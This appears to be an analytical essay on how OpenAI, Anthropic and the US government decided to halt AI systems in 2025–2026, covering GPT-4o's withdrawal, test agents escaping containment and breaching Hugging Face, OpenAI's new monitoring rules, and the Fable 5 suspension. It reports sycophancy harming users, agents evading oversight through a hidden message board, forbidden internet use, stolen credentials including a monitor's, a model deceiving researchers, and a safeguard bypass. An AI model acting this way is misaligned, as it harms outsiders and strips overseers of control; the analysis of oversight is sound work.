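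OpenAI's most important promise was to treat behavior problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, based on qualitative evidence alone and even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Its first statement had promised users a choice of personalities.

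Users did get that choice by late 2025, when they could make ChatGPT "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". There is also some evidence of progress on the underlying fault. In October 2025, the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. This result would be expected if OpenAI had improved its testing, but it is little evidence of how the company now decides on a launch.

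Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches, because the public does not see the launches it calls off. In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The promise also fails Rosenbacke and colleagues' test, because OpenAI named no person who could block a launch over a vibe check.

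The pressure behind the April decision continued. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that OpenAI faced more competitive pressure than ever before. According to four employees, he wrote that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

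When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying subscribers got the model back. In its retirement notice for the model, OpenAI (2026) said some of these subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

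Public pressure made OpenAI withdraw HH in April and restore GPT-4o in August. The outcomes differed because people had used GPT-4o for much longer. HH was only a few days old when a familiar version replaced it, while GPT-4o had been available since May 2024, long enough for some people to think of it as a friend. Their attachment made the model harder to withdraw and so raised the stop threshold, even as evidence of harm grew. User complaints are therefore an unreliable way to detect sycophancy, because the people most affected by it may be the least likely to want it fixed.

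Altman faced the same users in a public question session in late October, where questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. He acknowledged that the model was harming some people but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. According to a February 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and this time it carried out the plan.

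OpenAI publicly justified the decision by saying that newer models now offered adjustable warmth and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that another reason was the model's potential for harm, which officials had said in internal meetings they found difficult to contain. The low usage figure was partly a result of OpenAI's own restrictions, since only people paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat.

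Those restrictions were a partial halt, and they made a full one less expensive. The Journal estimated that 0.1 percent could mean hundreds of thousands of people. If 500,000 people cancelled a $20 subscription, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month. Meanwhile, keeping the model had become riskier. Shortly before the retirement, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the suits helped push OpenAI to act. Eight states later sued the company, in October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

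### Was OpenAI right to remove it?

Users who wanted to keep GPT-4o argued that removing it would itself hurt people. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and had since helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said it had made her more confident, and feared that its removal could lead to suicides. Others compared the alarm about GPT-4o to earlier panics about video games. More than 20,000 people signed petitions. The model's supporters could also point to OpenAI's stated principle of treating adults like adults.

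The Human Line Project, a victim-support group, says that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it has collected involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for much of the period, so it would dominate such a list even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. The testimonies of people it helped have a similar weakness, because nobody knows how those people would have fared with a different model.

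Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 is more useful than either set of stories. If GPT-5 handles a crisis better, as the Stanford psychiatrists found, then keeping GPT-4o available exposed vulnerable people to an unnecessary risk. But GPT-5 could not replace the particular companion that some users felt they had. That loss is a good reason to withdraw a model gradually, with plenty of notice and some support, but a weaker reason to keep it indefinitely. Two weeks was short notice for users who OpenAI already knew were attached to GPT-4o.

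After GPT-4o's partial withdrawal in February, programmers could still reach it through OpenAI's API, the interface for building the company's models into other software. That access is due to end on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Supporters are still campaigning for the model. In October 2026, one of them proposed that OpenAI publish its weights as an archive, without the training data or methods, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). If the weights were public, OpenAI would not have to keep running the model for its supporters, but the company could no longer withdraw it.

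## OpenAI's test agents, May to August 2026

In spring and summer 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on its own computers. In July, some of them left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from a non-public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, running with reduced safeguards.

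Stopping the test agents was the same kind of decision as withdrawing a chatbot. The agents were running live, could harm outsiders, and would continue until somebody ordered a halt. The main difference was that no customers depended on them, so an unnecessary halt would have wasted only research time and computing power. That should have made OpenAI quick to act, but 54 days passed between the first time staff are known to have seen forbidden activity and the start of a lasting halt.

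The fullest account is the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. It traces the agents' actions, often to the minute, but covers most staff decisions in only a sentence or two.

### Two warnings that did not stop a run

Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents that were supposed to work separately. The team also saw agents using the internet when OpenAI had disallowed it. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whether its members told anyone or had the power to stop the training runs involved.

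The researchers probably had a strong incentive to continue, since stopping a training run delays the resulting model. But continuing a training run can make a fault worse, a risk that a finished chatbot does not carry. Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, and OpenAI later found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for probing off-limits parts of its systems. A partial halt might have been enough. The agents were passing messages through an internal service that supplied them with software, and OpenAI could have restricted their access to it, as it did in July, though this would have slowed some tasks.

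The second warning came on Saturday, June 27, when a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They found that the agents were using the internal service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

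The on-call staff knew that the activity was real and which test was causing it. The word "advised" suggests that someone else made the final decision, but OpenAI doesn't say who, or give reasons for the advice. Since the run continued, the on-call staff seem to have had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, regardless of who had formal authority.

Stopping a test run usually loses less than stopping a training run, because the company can start the test again. OpenAI still had a good reason to continue. It uses tests like ExploitGym to learn which safeguards a model needs before release, so halting one delays that information. That reason was weaker for the hardest tasks. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed on their message board.

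As an invented example, suppose that stopping the run would have cost $100,000 and a break-in at another company would cost $10 million. The stop threshold would then be about 1 percent, or 9 percent if stopping the run cost ten times as much. With figures like these, even a small suspicion is enough to justify stopping a test that can be repeated.

### A two-day halt

Late on July 4, the internal service crashed under the agents' heavy use. On July 5, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running less than six hours after they opened a security incident, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Early on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents were using the internet again.

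Stopping on July 5 caused unusually little disruption because the service had already failed. The decision to restart mattered more, and OpenAI does not say who approved it or what evidence that person needed. Two days left little time for the extensive testing that O'Brien and colleagues recommend before a restart. But more testing might also have missed the previously unknown weakness that the agents used next.

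The leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents apparently thought they were dealing with an ordinary security flaw. According to OpenAI's companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. Responders had found the board eight days earlier, on June 27, but the information had not reached their leaders.

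### From the alert to the last shutdown

The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems ran from July 11 to July 13. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have decided to let it continue, because nobody there knew about it, and the tests kept running by default. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

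The alert that led to the halt came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Some of these belonged to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

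Responders probably spent some of the delay working out what to stop. The alert concerned unusual account activity, and they only later connected it to ExploitGym. Someone with undisputed authority to stop the tests would have faced the same problem. OpenAI does not say who gave the order, or whether anyone considered pausing all the tests that morning while the investigation continued.

On July 20, staff found evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face break-in, told Hugging Face, and blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By then the case for stopping was very strong, because staff knew about the harm and the test results mattered little by comparison.

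The halt took longer to carry out than to order, partly because an organization can only shut down the copies it knows are running. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down everything that used the research model's family. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. Someone then found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family still in use, and OpenAI shut it down on July 29, ten days after the alert.

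### Why OpenAI did not stop sooner

OpenAI's planned reforms suggest that nobody was clearly responsible for deciding whether to pause or end a run. The company has promised to clarify who may do so and to specify which teams must join the response. It says that agents' misbehavior does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. A security engineer might see notes left between agents as a research curiosity, while a researcher might see odd network traffic as a security matter, and each could assume the other was handling it.

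This could explain why nothing visible followed the observation in May. It is less convincing for June 27, when responders considered a halt and advised against it. Responders also shut systems down within hours on July 5 and July 19. OpenAI describes no occasion when someone wanted to stop a run but lacked the authority.

The evidence that information failed to reach leaders is stronger, because OpenAI admits it. If the people handling the July 5 incident had known what staff saw in May and June, they might have kept the tests off for longer. But OpenAI does not say whether anyone tried to tell them, or whether they asked. A company would also find it easier to admit poor communication than a deliberate decision to accept the risk.

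Leaders had received a more general warning. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes another passage from the article in which the workers say that no additional security protocols followed.

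The Times saw the messages, so they are good evidence of pressure to keep testing, but they are weaker evidence about the decision on June 27. The emails were about monitoring in general, and the on-call staff may never have seen them. OpenAI also did not plan to release the research model, so a release date could not have applied to it directly, though one could have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was newly on the market by late July.

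Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) similarly reports that staff had been taking security concerns to top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Those complaints were about the company's security practices in general, so they provide little evidence of how it handled a particular alert.

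凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times investigation, reports that employees said Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved. If so, identifiable people at the top could have stopped a run. The confusion would have been lower in the organization, over which signals were serious enough to bring to them.

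Poor communication therefore best explains the quick restart in July, and a misjudgment of the danger best explains the advice in June. Commercial pressure may have contributed to both, because it helps explain why OpenAI was testing its models with so little monitoring. Staffing may have mattered too, since the alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends, the second during the Independence Day holiday. OpenAI does not discuss whether that slowed its response.

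OpenAI has shown that it can halt an internal system because of its behavior. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a different model, built for long tasks, that a limited group of staff was using. They saw failures that earlier tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access until it had added new tests and monitoring. Those staff could see the model's mistakes directly, whereas thousands of automated test runs may have no one watching.

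### How much is hindsight

The two documents that OpenAI published on August 26 differ slightly in their assessment of the early warnings. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". In the companion post, it uses "should" instead of "could".

The signals were harder to interpret at the time than they are now. Models often cheat on tests, usually in harmless ways such as looking up an answer on a public website, so a team that saw forbidden internet access in May could reasonably have taken it for another harmless case. OpenAI does not say how many similar signals its staff saw that spring or how many led to nothing, and an outsider would need both numbers to judge the team fairly.

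The later decisions are harder to defend on the grounds that the danger was clear only in hindsight. By June 27, responders had confirmed that agents were moving through the network in a way nobody intended. By July 5, they had evidence of a serious compromise. They could have concluded that the tests were not properly contained without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping the June 27 run might not have prevented the attack, though, since a later run could have found the same weaknesses. OpenAI would have had to keep the tests halted until it understood what the agents were doing.

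OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Forlini. Apart from the restart, the main human decisions fell outside that window. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) count several missed chances going back to late May and criticize the investigation's limits. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

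Government investigators may be able to obtain it. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that an inquiry into why the agents misbehaved could end up building the company's defense. They want investigators to concentrate on how management designed the tests and what it decided. They are right about the halt decisions, because an analysis of the agents' reasoning cannot explain why the on-call staff let the run continue on June 27.

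### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed what happens after a severe alert. Its expanded monitoring system examines models' actions and the reasoning they write out as they work, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Anyone who responds to the page may end the experiment. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

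The permission to end an experiment is a pre-authorized stop right. The expectation to pause goes further, because somebody now has to make a strong case for continuing. In June, the run continued because nobody had made a strong enough case for stopping it.

How cautious this is depends on what "conclusively" means. If it means 99 percent certain, the teams should pause whenever the chance of real danger is above 1 percent, which is the right threshold if missing a real danger is 99 times as bad as a false stop. If it means 95 percent certain, the ratio drops to 19. Either ratio is plausible for a repeatable test, but less obviously so for a large training run that occupies expensive hardware.

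False stops could be common. Suppose OpenAI gets 100 severe alerts in a month, only two of them are genuine, and staff can clear 60 percent of the false ones within half an hour. They would pause 39 safe experiments to catch two dangerous ones. The rule would still be worthwhile if each warranted pause prevented a loss at least 20 times as large as the loss from a false stop. But researchers who repeatedly lose work for no reason may press responders to clear alerts quickly, and responders may develop alert fatigue. OpenAI's August announcements give no false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how serious this problem is.

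The rule is also ambiguous when applied to the earlier decisions. The alert on June 27 was accurate, and responders confirmed during their investigation that agents had caused the activity. The rule would therefore have required a pause if a false alert means one where nothing unusual happened. But if it means one where nothing dangerous happened, the same staff could have made the same misjudgment and let the run continue. Whether the rule required a pause would also depend on whether OpenAI ranked the alert as severe, and in August the company was still developing its severity levels.

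The rule might have helped more on July 19. A pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But the rule covers alerts from the new monitoring system, and that day's alert came from a conventional cybersecurity tool. Responders would also have needed to know which experiment to pause. OpenAI is building software that can find and halt all tests of a given type across the company while staff look for the cause.

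The published wording is unclear about what happens if the three teams disagree. Suppose each team would wrongly clear an alert about a dangerous experiment 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. Then 49 percent of these experiments would keep running if any one team could clear the alert, compared with less than 1 percent if all three had to agree to clear it.

The rule also did not yet cover what happens when nobody answers a page. In late August, OpenAI was still working on a system to end a test automatically if nobody responded within a short time. Until that system is in place, a test keeps running if its responders are asleep or out of reach. OpenAI eventually aims for fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, which would avoid the delay of waiting for a person but would also remove someone who might recognize a false alarm.

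OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitors during its review of the incident to better spot the kinds of behavior that had occurred, and a monitor tuned to a past incident should do well on that incident. The estimate also doesn't cover whether anyone would have acted on the page.

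### Who will decide next time

OpenAI plans to add a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. The procedure is meant to settle who can pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders, and approve a restart. Restart approval is important given how quickly the tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI has also become stricter about restarts in practice. After the incident, it individually reviewed every workload, including lower-risk cybersecurity tests, before allowing it to resume.

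The plan lists decisions but does not yet say who will make them, so it would fail Rosenbacke and colleagues' test. Reporting how long responders take to pause experiments, and how many pages go unanswered, would let outsiders check the 30-minute rule.

### The August training pause

OpenAI also halted some of its most valuable work. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running its most advanced models on research computers if the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the company announced these steps on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

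The company's two reasons were the Hugging Face incident and Astra, an upcoming model that early tests suggested might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

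OpenAI presented the two reasons as separate, and Astra did not take part in the attack on Hugging Face. But the two reasons were connected, because another model from Astra's family had taken part in the July 19 activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Mowshowitz quotes Altman as saying that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was a good time to slow down.

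The pause was partial. Smaller training runs continued so that OpenAI could study how models behaved and test its safeguards, and work that met the new requirements could resume. This is a sensible way to make a halt less disruptive, since a full stop would have included the research needed to end the pause. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first.

OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused great cost and delay to its research, but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI was absorbing this continuing expense while preparing to go public.

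Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. A White House official said that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. But safety experts had told Fortune (2026) in July that OpenAI's own policy may have required it to pause development of the models behind the attack. If they were right, OpenAI was partly following its own policy when it paused.

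A two-week limit makes a pause easier to accept, but the pause may end before the problem is fixed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and argued that it should last as long as the company needs to meet a safety standard. OpenAI came closer to this with its largest run, which it held until it had more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. It did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

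OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, within weeks of the pause. Later that month it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). In internal tests, the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). OpenAI had expected to release it in October, so no customers depended on it yet.

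## The US government's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order that took Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline worldwide three days after their launch. Anthropic thought the models were safe to run and had not agreed to withdraw them. OpenAI, by contrast, decided for itself when to withdraw its chatbot update and when to pause its tests.

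### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems, through a program called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its requests and answers, and diverted risky requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the government had known the launch date and had not objected.

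Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies had contacted senior officials by Friday morning.

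Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but committed to nothing, and that Bessent called this a "bad decision". The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, users had lost access.

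### Why an order about foreigners stopped the models for everyone

The order required Anthropic to get a government license before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

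The worldwide halt was intentional. When Amodei phoned the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that night to point out that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Export law gave the government a fast way to act. The Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement at once and without public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that such a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications (S&P Global, 2026).

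It is uncertain whether the law allowed this. The department had applied export controls to AI chips, but *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites legal commentators who called this the first time anyone had enforced them against access to a running model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical, because a person who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model's weights or source code. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country.

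These doubts did not delay the halt. Anthropic objected publicly but complied the same evening, presumably because testing the order in court would have risked the penalties. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the government had real authority over the models that night, even if a judge might later have found that it lacked formal authority.

### The dispute over the risk

Administration officials thought Anthropic had released a dangerous model to the public with safeguards that did not work. They had the National Security Agency (NSA) check Amazon's findings and believed they had proof. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". The administration described the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the problem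 or withdraw the model. Asked about Jassy's role, Kessler said "It wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed the decision to the government's own evaluation of the risk.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that night, Anthropic called the finding narrow. It wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases. Anthropic did not object to the government having a stop right, but wanted it exercised through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

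Anthropic published more evidence on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

Anthropic and the government were partly addressing different questions. Anthropic looked at what an attacker would gain from this bypass, and its tests suggest very little. The government's worry makes more sense if it was about the safeguards in general, because if a few days of testing found one gap, there might be worse ones. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself considered the model too risky to release publicly without safeguards,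 so safeguards that are easy to bypass could create a serious national security risk. Anthropic's best reply is that nobody had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behavior, despite thousands of hours of testing before launch.

Most outside security experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Moussouris thought the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter calling for the models' return, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter said the government had acted "without any real risk to justify it". Moussouris's opinion carries more weight because it is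 based on the report, though Anthropic supplied the copy. The signatories could not have weighed any evidence the government kept secret.

*Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian, takes the threat more seriously but still opposes the order. Mozilla had early access to a Mythos model, and Krikorian believes the officials who said the capability was real. But it was no longer confined to Anthropic. In a simulated cyberattack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and the earlier Mythos Preview in three. That difference is too small to support an administration official's claim that no other model had reached Mythos's level, but ten attempts are too few to rule the claim out.

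Distrust probably influenced the decision too. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its refusal to let the military use its models without restrictions. The government had approved 111 additional organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's finding may have triggered the order without being the main reason for it.

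### Was it a false stop?

The public evidence suggests that it was. The reported bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, and no one has publicly described an attack that used it. But Anthropic ran the comparison with other models, and the government has not released its own tests. In June, officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to stop publishing its evaluations.

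The government's test results and Anthropic's own records could settle much of the question. The test results would help if they show what Fable 5 did under the bypass that other models could not. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so it still held the conversations from June 9 to 12 throughout the suspension and could have searched them for misuse. On June 12 it said only that nobody had shown it a worrying bypass that led to harm, which is a weaker claim than saying it had looked and found none.

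Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, so a clean record since July would not show that the June version was safe. The lifting of the controls does not show it either, since officials may have acted because the fix worked, because they had overestimated the risk, or because industry pressured them. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This supports Anthropic's position, but safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap worth closing.

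A false stop can also be a reasonable decision at the time. A credible company had warned officials about a model, and the model's own developer had stressed its dangers. The threshold for stopping a model is also low if a cyberattack could cripple a bank or a power grid. But better evidence was easy to get. By Friday night Anthropic had established that other public models could find the same flaws. The government could have run that comparison itself before sending the letter, and it is not known whether the NSA did.

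A temporary, partial halt might have addressed the risk. Fable 5 already sent some requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic could perhaps have diverted all security-related programming there until it had a better classifier. That would have annoyed programmers but left the model available for everything else. It is unclear whether either side proposed this.

### Who paid for the halt

Developers found automated work frozen partway through, and companies rushed to switch to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Some companies stood to lose large time savings. In early testing, the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken its engineers more than two months. Subscribers on several paid plans lost ten days of a two-week introductory period in which Fable 5 cost nothing extra. When the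 model returned, Anthropic gave them another week at no extra charge, for up to half of their usage limits.

Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada, so it would have been affected even if Anthropic could have checked nationalities. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

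"Existential" seems exaggerated. Fable 5 had been available for three days, too short for a business to come to rely heavily on it. Anthropic's older models still worked, and Legion's competitors had lost Fable 5 too. The same order a year later would have affected companies that had rebuilt their products around Fable 5, making the harm much easier to believe.

The halt also interrupted safety work. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. Defenders lost a tool for finding software flaws before attackers do. Krikorian writes that a single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser included fixes for 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview.

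Anthropic's own losses are hard to measure. Its stock market prospectus warned that similar government actions could recur and seriously damage its reputation, but Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) gives no figure for revenue lost in June. The forecasting company FutureSearch put its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's valuation at about $627 billion during the suspension and raised it toward $720 billion afterwards. Its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These estimates come from one company's model, but they suggest the suspension mainly increased the risk of a very bad outcome.

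### Eighteen days to restart

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. There was no published standard for what would be enough instead.

Mythos 5, the less guarded of the two models, returned first. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access for a list of approved organizations and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time. About 200 firms had used Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's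 Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government trusted known users more than filters.

More people had to approve Fable 5's return. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic argued at first that it had already resolved the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and asked for more, and the heads of several agencies then approved the revised changes one after another. As of June 27, the Pentagon and the NSA had still not agreed. The Pentagon therefore had a say in whether the model returned while Anthropic was suing the department.

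The final fix was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, so some disruption to users continued after the suspension ended.

Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, the company agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, and staff and computing power for testing. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

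Training the classifier and having the agencies test it took up part of the 18 days. But the approval rule had also changed, because one department could start the halt and several had to agree to end it. If six agencies each had an 80 percent chance of accepting a given fix, and judged it independently, all six would accept it only 26 percent of the time. The models also now stayed off by default until everyone was satisfied, and nobody faced a deadline.

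O'Brien and colleagues recommend making it harder to restart a system than to halt it, and a second review by CAISI and the NSA fits that advice. Such a review works better when the reviewers say in advance what they will accept, but Anthropic learned the standard only by having a fix rejected.

### What an outside stop right does to delay and error

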